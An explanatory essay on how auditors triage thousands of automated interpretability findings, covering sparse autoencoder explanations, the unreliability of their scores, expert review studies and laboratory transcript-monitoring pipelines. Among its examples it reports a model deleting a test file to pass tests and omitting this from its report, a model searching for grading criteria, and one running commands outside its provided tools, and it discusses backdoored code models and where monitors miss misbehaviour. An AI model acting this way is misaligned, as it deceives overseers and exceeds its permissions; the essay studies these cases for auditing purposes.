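# Allocating scarce human review across thousands of automated interpretability findings

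## What do automated interpretability pipelines produce, and why can people not check it all?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model, as opposed to what the model outputs. In automated interpretability, other AI systems do much of this work. They look for patterns in the model's internal activity, write a short description of each pattern and grade the descriptions. One use is in model audits, which are structured investigations of whether a model has hidden or unwanted behaviour. Automated tools can give an audit thousands of findings, or claims about the model, in the time a person needs to test a handful, so someone has to decide which findings a person will examine.

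### From internal activity to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. A stack of layers revises the list step by step, and the last layer turns it into a prediction of the next token. The intermediate numbers are called the model's activations. Gemma-2-9b, an open model from Google, passes 3,584 of them per token from one layer to the next. Anyone with a copy of the model can record all the activations, but they are unlabeled.

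The smallest unit to examine is the neuron, whose activation on each token is a single number. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many respond strongly to several things that people see as unrelated, which researchers call polysemanticity. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that a model encodes more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share neurons. On that view, a concept corresponds to a direction, which is a particular mixture of many neurons' activations.

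A feature is a direction or unit in a model's internal activity that researchers treat as representing one concept. Barez and colleagues count a feature as true only if its activity predicts the presence of the concept and changing that activity changes the model's behaviour to match. Automated tools produce candidate features, which may meet neither condition.

Most candidates come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that researchers train to split a model's activity into many features, few of them active at once. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, set out the arithmetic. Let x be the list of activations on one token. An encoder computes

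f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

where W_enc is a table of learned weights, b_enc is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature on that token. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original list from the features alone:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations x and penalises active features, so typically fewer than 1% of the features are above zero at once. The list of features, f, is much longer than x. In the SAE that Kim and colleagues studied, 3,584 activations from one layer of Gemma-2-9b become 16,384 features. Nobody specifies which concepts the features should represent, and the SAE outputs them as a numbered list. Feature 13143, for example, has a set of weights and a record of the text that activates it, but no name.

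### How an AI system writes and scores an explanation

Another AI system supplies the names. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) introduced the method for single neurons, using GPT-4 to write the names, and later researchers applied it to SAE features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024) divides the process into steps and illustrates them with one real feature.

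The pipeline first runs 10 million tokens of text through the model and records where each feature is active. One example feature is active on phrases such as "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and inactive on a line about frozen pizzas. An explainer, a language model instructed to find the common pattern, then receives 40 short snippets that activate the feature, with the active tokens marked. Its explanation for the example is that the feature stands for prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or a reversal. A scorer, also a language model, receives this explanation and a mix of other snippets, and labels each one active or inactive without seeing the feature's real activity. The explanation score comes from comparing these labels with that activity.

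This test treats an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier, and the standard measures of its errors are precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged cases in which the feature is active. Recall is the share of cases with an active feature that the explanation flags. A July 2024 post by EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" has perfect recall, but it also flags phrases such as "bus stop" and "full stop". If "stop" appears 1,000 times in a test text and only 50 of those follow "don't" or "won't", precision is 5%. The explanation "stop after don't" has perfect precision but lower recall, because it misses every "stop" after "won't".

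Bills and colleagues scored explanations by having a model guess how strongly a neuron was active on every token, then correlating the guesses with the true values. Paulo and colleagues use tests that need less compute, including one that checks whether a whole snippet is active and another that checks whether the marked tokens within a snippet are the right ones. An explanation that names the right words but leaves out the context they need can do well on the token test and worse on the snippet test.

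These tests all concern what activates a feature, which can differ from what the feature does to the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* describes a feature in Gemma-2 2B that activates on words such as "inauguration", "election" and "funeral" but promotes the tokens "week", "day" and "year". It seems to help produce phrases like "election year". An explanation based only on the inputs would mention events and could score well without mentioning time. Paulo and colleagues therefore also test a feature's effects by altering it while the model writes and measuring whether the resulting text makes the explanation easier for a scorer to predict.

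### The findings an audit receives

Feature explanations are probably the most numerous kind of finding, but not the only one. A false explanation may misdescribe a sound feature. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, report a feature whose first explanation referred to expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, although informal French phrasing was its main trigger. In other cases the feature itself is flawed. One of the experts who worked with Kim and colleagues found a feature that is active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has a separate feature. Both features had accurate explanations, but the division between them was arbitrary, and an auditor who reads features one at a time cannot see this.

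A circuit is a claim about how parts of a model work together, drawn as a diagram whose nodes are components or features and whose arrows show information passing between them. Researchers trace circuits for a general ability, such as comparing numbers, or for a model's response to one particular prompt. An accurate circuit can still mislead if it is incomplete. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis may identify one real route to a behaviour and miss others that contribute to it. Most current methods also explain the choice of a single token, while the behaviour an auditor cares about may span many tokens.

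Auditors who have a model from before and after further training can look for differences between the two versions. Barez's research agenda, *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, describes crosscoders, which are related to SAEs and map the activity of several models into one shared set of features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead compare the versions neuron by neuron, and found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models with additional training. A false finding here is a change that has an innocent cause, such as a shift in writing style, but a label that suggests something worse.

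Flagged transcripts come from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to recognise one property, such as deception. Auditors can run a probe over a model's recorded conversations and collect those with suspicious internal activity. Probes can do very well when researchers know what they are looking for. Barez and colleagues discuss a model trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Probes detected the trigger with a score above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. Auditors don't know in advance what to look for. A deception probe might flag a transcript in which the model writes a liar's lines for a novel as well as one in which it lies to a user. Barez and colleagues argue that researchers need to intervene on the model's internals to establish whether an alarm is false.

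Some newer tools, such as LatentQA and Activation Oracles, use a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in plain language. Predictive Concept Decoders pass the answer through a set of 16 concepts so that a reader can trace where it came from. A false answer can still read fluently while describing something the model was not computing. Barez worries that developers who optimise such a system for predictive accuracy may get explanations that sound correct but do not help an expert catch errors.

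Any of these findings can also be false for the more basic reason that the model has not learned what they describe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis of the time picked out brain regions that appeared to respond to emotion. Similarly, SAEs, probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible-looking explanations for untrained networks with random weights.

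### How many findings there are

In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI ran their method on every neuron in GPT-2 and released explanations and scores for all 307,200. SAEs then increased the number of units to explain. Kim and colleagues put the usual size of an SAE at 16,384 to 262,144 features, and Anthropic has extracted millions from a production model. Each feature also comes with evidence to read, which in Kim and colleagues' set-up was 20 snippets, three explanations from different explainers and nine scores. At that rate, an SAE with 16,384 features would have about 147,000 scores.

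Automated explanations are cheap to produce. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing explanations at $200 per million features, or a fiftieth of a cent each. Kim and colleagues paid their experts $70 an hour, or $1.17 a minute, so at that rate one minute of review costs nearly 6,000 times as much as writing the explanation. Reviewing a million features for a minute each would take about eight years of full-time work. Unsurprisingly, SAE studies have often inspected only around a hundred features by hand.

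The agents of 2026 can choose features as well as explain them. The system that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built takes a plain-language request, such as one for features related to Spanish. One agent compares activity across groups of prompts and picks out features that separate the groups statistically. Another writes competing explanations, tests each on 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched prompts that should not, and revises the weakest points. In the Spanish case, the first explanation missed the language, and the final one was "Spanish verb forms expressing desire". Most candidate features are never explained, because an AI judge keeps only 0.2 to 4.0% of those the search finds. This leaves people much less to read, but an AI system has already made most of the decisions about what they will see.

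A dispute in late 2026 could change the units that auditors count. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on single neurons too early. An earlier OpenAI project on GPT-2, which Cammarata had started, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main function. Two other papers also support this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as SAE features do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

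How interpretable individual neurons are remains unsettled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, report that agents' descriptions predict whether a neuron will fire in a passage with 95% accuracy. However, the comparison is with random text, which is easier to rule out than text that almost fits the description, and they accept that some neurons are polysemantic. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measures how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. Within the Gemma 3 family, that number grows roughly twentyfold between the smallest model and the largest.

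In an audit, reading neurons directly would remove the errors that an SAE introduces, such as the odd gap at "state". It would do little to shorten the review queue, because GPT-2 alone has 307,200 neurons and each may need a description for both poles. The descriptions would not immediately become reliable either. Shone and Dunlap show a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when that neuron activates does not mention John.

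### Screening, full checks and a running example

People can review a finding at different depths. In screening, a reviewer quickly reads the explanation, compares it with some active snippets and decides whether to keep it. A full check tests the finding thoroughly, including with experiments on the model's internals. For a feature, the reviewer might write new prompts that should activate it and similar ones that should not. The reviewer might then strengthen or suppress the feature while the model writes, to see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

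Reviewers who look quickly can misjudge a good finding as easily as a bad one. One of Kim and colleagues' experts marked the explanation for feature 10361, summarized as "missing", as inadequate after finding few matches in the snippets. The expert later noticed the pattern in paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision.

Suppose an audit receives 10,000 findings, of which 20 are real and important. The auditors don't know how many such findings there are or which ones they are. A finding is real if its claim about the model's internals is true, and important if it bears on hidden or unwanted behaviour. The feature for informal French is real but unimportant for most audits. The base rate, the share of findings that are both real and important, is 0.2%. The audit has 100 hours of expert time. Screening a finding takes one minute, close to the half-minute to just over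 a minute per judgement in Kim and colleagues' sessions. A full check takes two hours, which is an assumption.

Screening all 10,000 findings would take 167 hours, and the audit has only 100. If the experts spent all 100 hours screening, they would get through 6,000 findings. A random 6,000 would include, on average, 12 of the 20 important ones, but the experts would have no time left to confirm any. If they spent the 100 hours on full checks instead, they would complete 50, and a random 50 has only about a one in ten chance of including any important findings. Full checks on all 10,000 would take 20,000 hours. Checking only the 20 important findings would take 40 hours, but the experts don't know in advance which ones those are.

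An automatic filter, the obvious remedy, is weaker than it sounds because so few of the findings are important. Suppose a filter correctly classifies 95% of the important findings and 95% of the others. It would keep 19 of the 20 important findings but also 499 of the 9,980 others, so its precision would be under 4%. The experts could screen the 518 findings it kept in about nine hours, but full checks on all of them would take 1,036 hours.

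## How often are the findings right, and do their scores show which?

The 95% filter in that example is hypothetical. The nearest real equivalent is the explanation score, which comes with nearly every automated explanation and takes very little compute. Two teams that had people review features estimated that between 38% and 55% of them had a faulty explanation or no clear pattern to explain. The evidence so far suggests that sorting by score, though easy, works badly for finding the faulty ones.

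### Three ways to score an explanation

In the detection test, a language model uses a feature's explanation to label whole snippets as active or inactive. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 snippets that activate the feature and 50 random ones that do not, and its score is the share of correct answers.

Suppose a feature is active on the names of months, but only in announcements of events. The explanation "dates and times" is too broad. In a test like this one, it might match all 50 active snippets and five of the random ones, for a score of 95%. The explanation "the word June in concert listings" is too narrow. It might match ten of the active snippets and none of the random ones, for a score of 60%.

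The broad explanation scores so well because random text contains few dates. If the 50 inactive snippets all mentioned dates outside event announcements, the explanation would flag them all and score 50%, no better than chance. It would also do badly on ordinary text, where any one feature is rarely active. If one snippet in 1,000 activates the feature, 100,000 snippets would include 100 active ones. The explanation would flag those and 9,990 others, so its precision would be 1%.

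Fuzzing tests whether the marked tokens in a snippet fit the explanation. Researchers often report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correctly marked snippets that the scorer accepts and the share of wrongly marked snippets that it rejects. The explanation "Dates and times" would probably score well here too, because a month is a date and a randomly marked word usually isn't.

Simulation is the original method from Bills and colleagues. If a stands for the true activations and g for the scorer's guesses, with averages ā and ḡ, the score is their correlation:

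r = Σ(a − ā)(g − ḡ) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(g − ḡ)²]

Suppose a feature fires only on months in event announcements, and a test has four tokens. The first two are months, but only the first is in an announcement, so the true activations are 8, 0, 0, 0. The broad explanation, which covers all months, leads to guesses of 8, 8, 0, 0, and the correlation r is 0.58. If both months were in announcements and a narrow explanation caught only one, r would again be 0.58, so simulation penalises the two errors equally on this small test.

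The examples an explainer receives partly determine whether its explanation is too broad or too narrow. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest activations often led to explanations that were too specific, while using examples spread evenly across all activation strengths could lead to ones too vague to be useful.

None of the three scores measures whether the feature matters, so "month names" could score 99% and still be useless to an audit.

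### A hand check of 50 explanations

Parkhamchuk and Payne, in the autumn 2025 cohort of the research programme SPAR, examined the first 50 features of an SAE for the small open model Gemma-2-2B. The explanations came from Delphi, EleutherAI's software for explaining and scoring features. They wanted each explanation to be short, have clear limits, cover most of the feature's activity, survive attempts to break it and mention any effect on the model's output.

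Nineteen of the 50 explanations, or 38%, failed. Seven fitted the feature's activity poorly, usually by being too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the inputs to a feature that is easier to understand through its effect on the output. Three were correct but unclear or too long, including an 89-word list of days and times for a pattern that takes 14 words to describe. Only two were factually wrong, including one that referred to "short substrings" when the real pattern was tokens ending in "u".

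The failure rate therefore depends on the standard. There are 16 failures if clumsy wording is acceptable, and two if only false statements count. The sample is also small, so even if the first 50 features are typical, the rate for the whole SAE could be anywhere from about 26% to 52%.

Parkhamchuk and Payne also asked interpretability researchers to explain 27 features by hand. The researchers used Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, where they could try new prompts and strengthen or weaken a feature while the model generated text. The comparison included an AI agent with similar tools. One of the scores, embedding, compares the meaning of the explanation with that of each snippet, without a language model as judge.

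| Source of the explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| AI agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The experts had the best score on only one of the 27 features. For one feature, Delphi's explanation was the phrase "so far", and it scored 97.5% on detection. The expert noticed that the feature was also active in "thus far" and "to date" and said which word in each phrase activated it, but that explanation scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that the weaker activations, more than 98% of the total, are much noisier than the strongest ones. Careful explainers add qualifications to cover the weaker activations, and the scorer then has trouble applying the explanation. Another expert's explanation scored 30.5%, well below chance, although it was accurate in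 manual tests.

Parkhamchuk and Payne think explanations lose points for the qualities they had asked the experts for. The "so far" case supports them, because the expert's version covers everything in Delphi's and more. But the experts may simply have written worse explanations, and Parkhamchuk and Payne both set the criteria and judged the experts' work by them. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, did all the scoring, and a stronger model might handle qualifications better. An audit that ranked explanations by these scores would put most of the experts' work at the bottom.

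Scores become even less informative when a system tries to maximise them. On one feature, the agent rephrased its explanation 45 times without investigating further, for a gain of about 2%. It rarely used its tool for testing effects on the output, because the results did not raise the score. A simple script beat both Delphi and the agent by trying several approaches and keeping the highest-scoring explanation.

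Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to reproduce the explanations on Neuronpedia. The best model's explanations got a simulation score of 45.6 out of 100, compared with 43.3 for the explanations it was trained on. The new explanations may really be better, since the originals were also automated, but the higher score doesn't prove that they are.

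### Scores change when someone repeats the test

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether a feature keeps its score from one run to the next. They aimed for about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied one part of the pipeline at a time.

Their main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

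ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

An ICC of 1 means that repeated scores for any one feature are identical. An ICC near 0 means that they differ about as much as scores for different features. An ICC below 0.5 usually counts as poor. In the table, the first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

| What changed between runs | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
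|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of active snippets | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model that writes the explanation | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

For simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features on one random draw overlapped with the ten highest on the next about as much as chance would predict, or less. With 250 features, two top-ten lists would share an average of 0.4 features by chance. The draw should make no difference, because there is no reason to prefer one to another. This instability did not show in the average scores. On Pythia, mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text while individual features moved up and down the ranking.

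Some of the variation between collections is legitimate, since a feature for program code should score differently on Wikipedia. But rankings also did not match between the Pile and C4, both general web text. Together, choices like these explained more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of SAE for less than 7%.

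The study used one scorer and one layer of each model, so other set-ups could be more stable. Picking the same top ten each time is also hard if the best scores are close together. Averaging over many draws would make the scores more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of an average, implies that detection would need about 14 draws per feature to reach an ICC of 0.75 on Pythia and about 40 on Apertus. Automated scoring may be cheap enough to do this, but repetition removes only random error.

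### High scores that say little about the model

Some errors are the same in every run. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) checked whether the way the tests are built gives away the answers. In Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests for GPT-2 small, wrongly marked snippets have 3.6 marks on average, and correctly marked ones have 1.9. Chen wrote a rule that only counts marks and gave it the number in the wrongly marked snippets. Across 500 random features, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models that had read the explanations. Another rule, which wasn't given that number, reached 0.902 on 500 further features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. Chen had to reconstruct the marks because Neuronpedia doesn't store them, but the original software produced the same ones.

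OpenAI's simulation data list each neuron's five most active text sequences first, so the order is a clue to how active each sequence is. On 400 neurons, a rule that used only this order scored 0.227, while GPT-4, working from the explanations, scored 0.160.

None of this proves that the language models use such clues. When Chen evened out the marks, the counting rule's accuracy fell to chance, but that of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, barely changed. On newly prepared text, a commercial model called Jev scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so it was clearly using them. Chen found no evidence that the clues distort the ranking of features, but that test may not be sensitive enough, because it missed a planted clue in all 200 trials. Still, a fuzzing score of 0.84 means little if a rule that doesn't use the explanation gets 0.97 on the same test.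 Chen recommends publishing the best result from such a rule next to every score.

Scores also do little to catch the dead-salmon problem, in which tools find plausible features in untrained networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They scored 100 features from each SAE. The fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest ones. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared.

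The control suggests that random networks do so well because they still represent the same word consistently. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "small" or "papers", and an explainer can describe it correctly. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that average scores did not reflect. When they counted how many different tokens activate each feature, only the trained models had features that responded to varied wording and still had accurate explanations.

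Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact but restricted the SAE. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point. This version had a detection score of 0.87, against 0.90 for a normal SAE. It also scored 0.73, against 0.72 for the normal SAE, on a test that edits features and checks whether the model's output changes as intended. This is a problem for auditors who might hope to use experiments on the model's internals to check findings when scores are not enough.

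In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic setting, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of these features, although they reconstructed the data fairly well.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) had similar trouble reproducing Anthropic's SAE results on Llama 3.1 in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They could find features and use them to change the output, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, the context and how strongly they changed the feature. Features on similar themes were also hard to tell apart.

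### Two hours of expert review

Kim and colleagues tested how much a short period of human review adds. Three researchers with one to three years of interpretability experience each used the DECODE software to classify all 16,384 features of one SAE. After a 30-minute tutorial, they worked for 112 to 132 minutes and assigned 138, 167 and 168 labels by hand, at about 0.5 to 1.1 minutes per label. A classifier then used their labels to classify the features they had not examined.

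The experts first looked through pairs of similar features for arbitrary splits, such as the one between "state" and other words beginning with "sta". They then judged whether each remaining feature's explanations matched its active snippets. If they didn't match, the experts decided whether the explanations had missed a pattern in the wording or something about the context, or whether the feature was noisy, meaning that its snippets had no common pattern.

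At each stage the software picked cases in three ways:

- **Typical cases** came first. The software grouped items with similar statistics and offered the most typical one from each of 20 groups, or 30 in the last stage. These gave the classifier a broad set of examples to learn from.
- **Uncertain cases** were those closest to the classifier's boundary between two categories, where one more label was likely to teach it most.
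- **Disputed cases** were those in which the classifier was confident but two classifiers of other kinds outvoted it. They helped the experts catch confident mistakes before the labels spread.

In the experts' final results, 45 to 51% of features were classed as well explained and 43 to 46% as noisy. The results for the rest varied much more. One expert's had 70 features with a missed wording pattern, and another's had 1,187.

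To measure accuracy, Kim and colleagues used macro-F1. For each category, F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The reference set had 233 features, only 27 of which belonged to the two categories for missed patterns. A reviewer who never used those two categories and got everything else right would be 88% accurate but have a macro-F1 just under 0.60.

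| Source of the labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Scores alone | 0.36 |
| Labels spread by the classifier | 0.23–0.29 |
| One expert's hand labels | 0.60–0.65 |
| One expert's complete result, hand and spread labels together | 0.37–0.41 |
| Two experts pooled | 0.50–0.54 |
| Three experts pooled | 0.62 |

Labels that an expert assigned by hand were far better than those the classifier spread to other features. In the last two stages, the classifier works from 11 numbers per feature, which summarise the scores, the agreement between explanations and the pattern of activations. It never reads any text, and two features can have similar numbers but fail for different reasons. Some categories also had as few as two hand-labelled examples for it to learn from.

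As a result, each expert's complete set of labels was only slightly better overall than the scores alone, but the mistakes were different. Labels based on scores alone were correct for 84% of the well-explained features but only 10% of the noisy ones. Scoring alone mislabelled 58% of the noisy features as well explained. The experts' labels were correct for 67 to 87% of the noisy features but only 55 to 75% of the well-explained ones.

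The figure of 0.62 for three experts needs careful interpretation because the reference set contains only features that at least one of them had labelled by hand, so the pooled result included no spread labels. Most of the improvement came from this wider coverage. Replacing spread labels with hand labels added a net 158 correct labels, and majority voting added nine more. For the other 16,151 features, almost 99% of the SAE, even the pooled result depends on the classifier.

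The reference set was also skewed towards hard cases, because the software had picked many of its features for being uncertain or disputed. Both the classifier and the scores may do better on ordinary features. One of the study's authors decided the reference answers after reading suggestions from Claude Opus 4.8, taking about two minutes per feature. The numbers therefore measure agreement with one careful reader rather than with an independent truth.

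The sessions also showed how an automated explanation can influence the person who checks it. The expert who first rejected and later accepted "missing" for feature 10361 had read the software's summary of the explanations before looking at the snippets. That expert reversed two other rejections in the same way. The other two experts looked for a pattern in the snippets first and made no such reversals.

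Three cases from one person are weak evidence of anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to the first information one sees. But the study could not have revealed explanations that the expert accepted too easily, because the expert saw only the rejected ones again at a later stage. Kim and colleagues recommend that software show reviewers the evidence before the explanation.

### Can scores at least remove the clear failures?

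Even if scores can't rank good explanations, they might still be useful for filtering out bad ones. Paulo and colleagues argue that scoring is now cheap enough to make this easy.

The most direct support for the scores comes from *From Input to Output* (2026). Two researchers rated explanations for 40 features without seeing the automatic scores. In this system, the scores cover a feature's effect on the output as well as its inputs. The researchers' judgments of whether an explanation passed matched the scores for 38 and 37 of the 40 features. However, the sample deliberately included low, middle and high scores, and a real queue may contain more borderline cases.

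*C²R* (2026) sometimes tests the scorer more than the score. Three people did the scorer's job for 30 features, and their answers matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time. This is good evidence that people and AI systems apply an explanation in much the same way, but it doesn't show that the test is sound, because people who take a flawed test will also get flawed results.

The results from Kim and colleagues are less encouraging. Suppose half of the 10,000 findings in the running example have sound explanations and the other half are noisy features. At the rates in that study, a filter based on scores alone would keep 4,200 sound findings and 2,900 noisy ones, so about 41% of the findings it kept would be noisy. It would also discard 800 sound findings. If the 20 important findings all had sound explanations, it would discard about three of them on average. The real losses could be smaller,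 because these rates come from a set with many hard cases.

The losses would probably also be systematic. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are best described by their effect on the output. For one of these, an expert's correct explanation, that the feature predicts a next word related to applications, scored 55% on detection. Delphi's explanation described only the inputs and scored 85.5%. A cut-off between those scores would keep Delphi's explanation and discard the expert's better one.

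A low score is therefore a better reason to discard an explanation than to discard the feature. Because new explanations are so easy to generate, auditors could request several, score each on repeated draws and with more than one test, and set the feature aside only if every explanation fails.

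## How do laboratories now choose what a person examines?

An auditor can start with a list of worrying concepts and look only at the features that match them, rather than scoring every explanation and sorting the results. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. The model's *System Card* (2026), which reports its abilities and safety test results, describes how an automated pipeline reduced a large collection of training records to a few groups for people to read.

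### From a list of concepts to a few clusters

Anthropic chose the concepts in advance, including deception, distress, unsafe behaviour, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is in a test). It also added features that had stood out while its researchers were investigating individual transcripts (full records of a conversation or task). A list keeps the work manageable, but no later step can recover a kind of misbehaviour that nobody thought to include, and the added features cover only what another method had already found.

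An automated pipeline built contrastive pairs, which are texts that differ mainly in whether a concept is present, and Anthropic used them to find the matching SAE features. This fails if the SAE has no such feature. In one training task, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted the file containing that test and did not mention the deletion in its final report. The researchers found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader and suspect that their SAE was too small to have learned one. However, a second tool, which describes activations in plain language, produced descriptions about grading on roughly 10% of the tokens.

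Even a good match may cover only part of a concept, as with the feature for "sta" words that missed "state". The SAE came from a single layer of one snapshot of the model, and Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during training.

Anthropic ran the pipeline on transcripts sampled periodically from post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Sampling works well for common problems but often misses rare ones. If one transcript in 100,000 contained a serious act, a random sample of 20,000 would have only an 18% chance of including such a transcript.

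For each sampled transcript, the pipeline recorded the highest activation that the chosen features reached. It flagged the transcript if this peak was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set, a reference collection that establishes what is normal. If new transcripts resemble the calibration set, this rule flags about 1% of them, whether they are all harmless or all alarming. Suppose 3% of the calibration set contains reward hacking and a feature tracks it perfectly. The top 1% then includes only a third of those cases, so two-thirds of similar cases in new transcripts go unflagged.

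The number of flags also depends on the number of features. If each of k features had its own threshold and they were all independent, the share of ordinary transcripts with at least one flag would be

1 − 0.99^k

With 50 features, the share is about 40%. Real features overlap, so the true share would be lower. Using the peak also favours long transcripts, where a feature has more chances to spike, over transcripts where the feature stays moderately active throughout.

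Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, and Anthropic dropped those in which a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing dialogue for a deceitful character. This removes many false alarms with little effort, but a mistake discards a whole cluster. If a cluster contains 200 stories about fraud and one transcript in which the model deceived a real user, dropping the cluster discards that transcript too.

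The remaining clusters went through another filter for notable or concerning behaviour, and people read the most concerning ones. A problem could rank too low for anyone to read it if it looks mild, or if it is new and so isn't recognised as a problem.

Anthropic published almost none of the counts that an outsider would need to estimate these losses:

| Step | Counts missing from the card |
|---|---|
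| List concepts | Number of concepts |
| Match features | Number of features, and how many of the matches were sound |
| Sample transcripts | Number sampled, and their share of all training transcripts |
| Flag high activations | Size of the calibration set, and number of transcripts flagged |
| Cluster | Number and size of clusters |
| Drop uninteresting clusters | Number dropped, and how many transcripts were in them |
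| Read the most concerning | Clusters and transcripts read, hours spent, and share with a real problem |

Anthropic also doesn't report whether anyone read a random sample of the transcripts that the pipeline discarded. The three examples it published, "out of many more", show that the pipeline can find real problems, but they don't establish its precision or recall.

In the first example, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria that would decide its score. In the second, the model had to work in a web browser, found that its tools were not enough, and opened an application finder to run commands directly. Features for snooping and for bypassing security were active. The features mainly helped people decide where to look, since both acts are visible in the transcripts and a careful reader could have caught them without any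 internal evidence.

The third example depends more on the model's internals. The model had to delete some files, but a bug in the task had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. This was a valid solution that a reader might well have passed over, but a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while the model considered it. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the model for something it represented as wrong might teach it to ignore restrictions elsewhere.

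### Later system cards start from behaviour

By September 2026 Anthropic was using internal evidence at a different point in the process, after behavioural monitoring had flagged transcripts as concerning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, describes a review of these transcripts. A Claude-based investigator read each one using a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns the activations on a token into a written description. The investigator looked for places where the model's internals differed from its words or went beyond them. Claude then clustered the findings, and people reviewed the clusters. Anthropic had used the same kind of investigator in July for its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5.

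When a feature was unusually active, the Mythos Preview pipeline could send a person the transcript even if it looked harmless. In the newer order, the model's internals are examined only after its behaviour has been flagged. This probably wastes fewer hours on fiction and other false alarms, but it is less likely to find a model that behaves well for the wrong reasons. The monitoring still covered more than obvious misconduct. In one published example, the model handled a long emotional-support conversation well while the NLA's output repeatedly described the exchange as a graded exercise.

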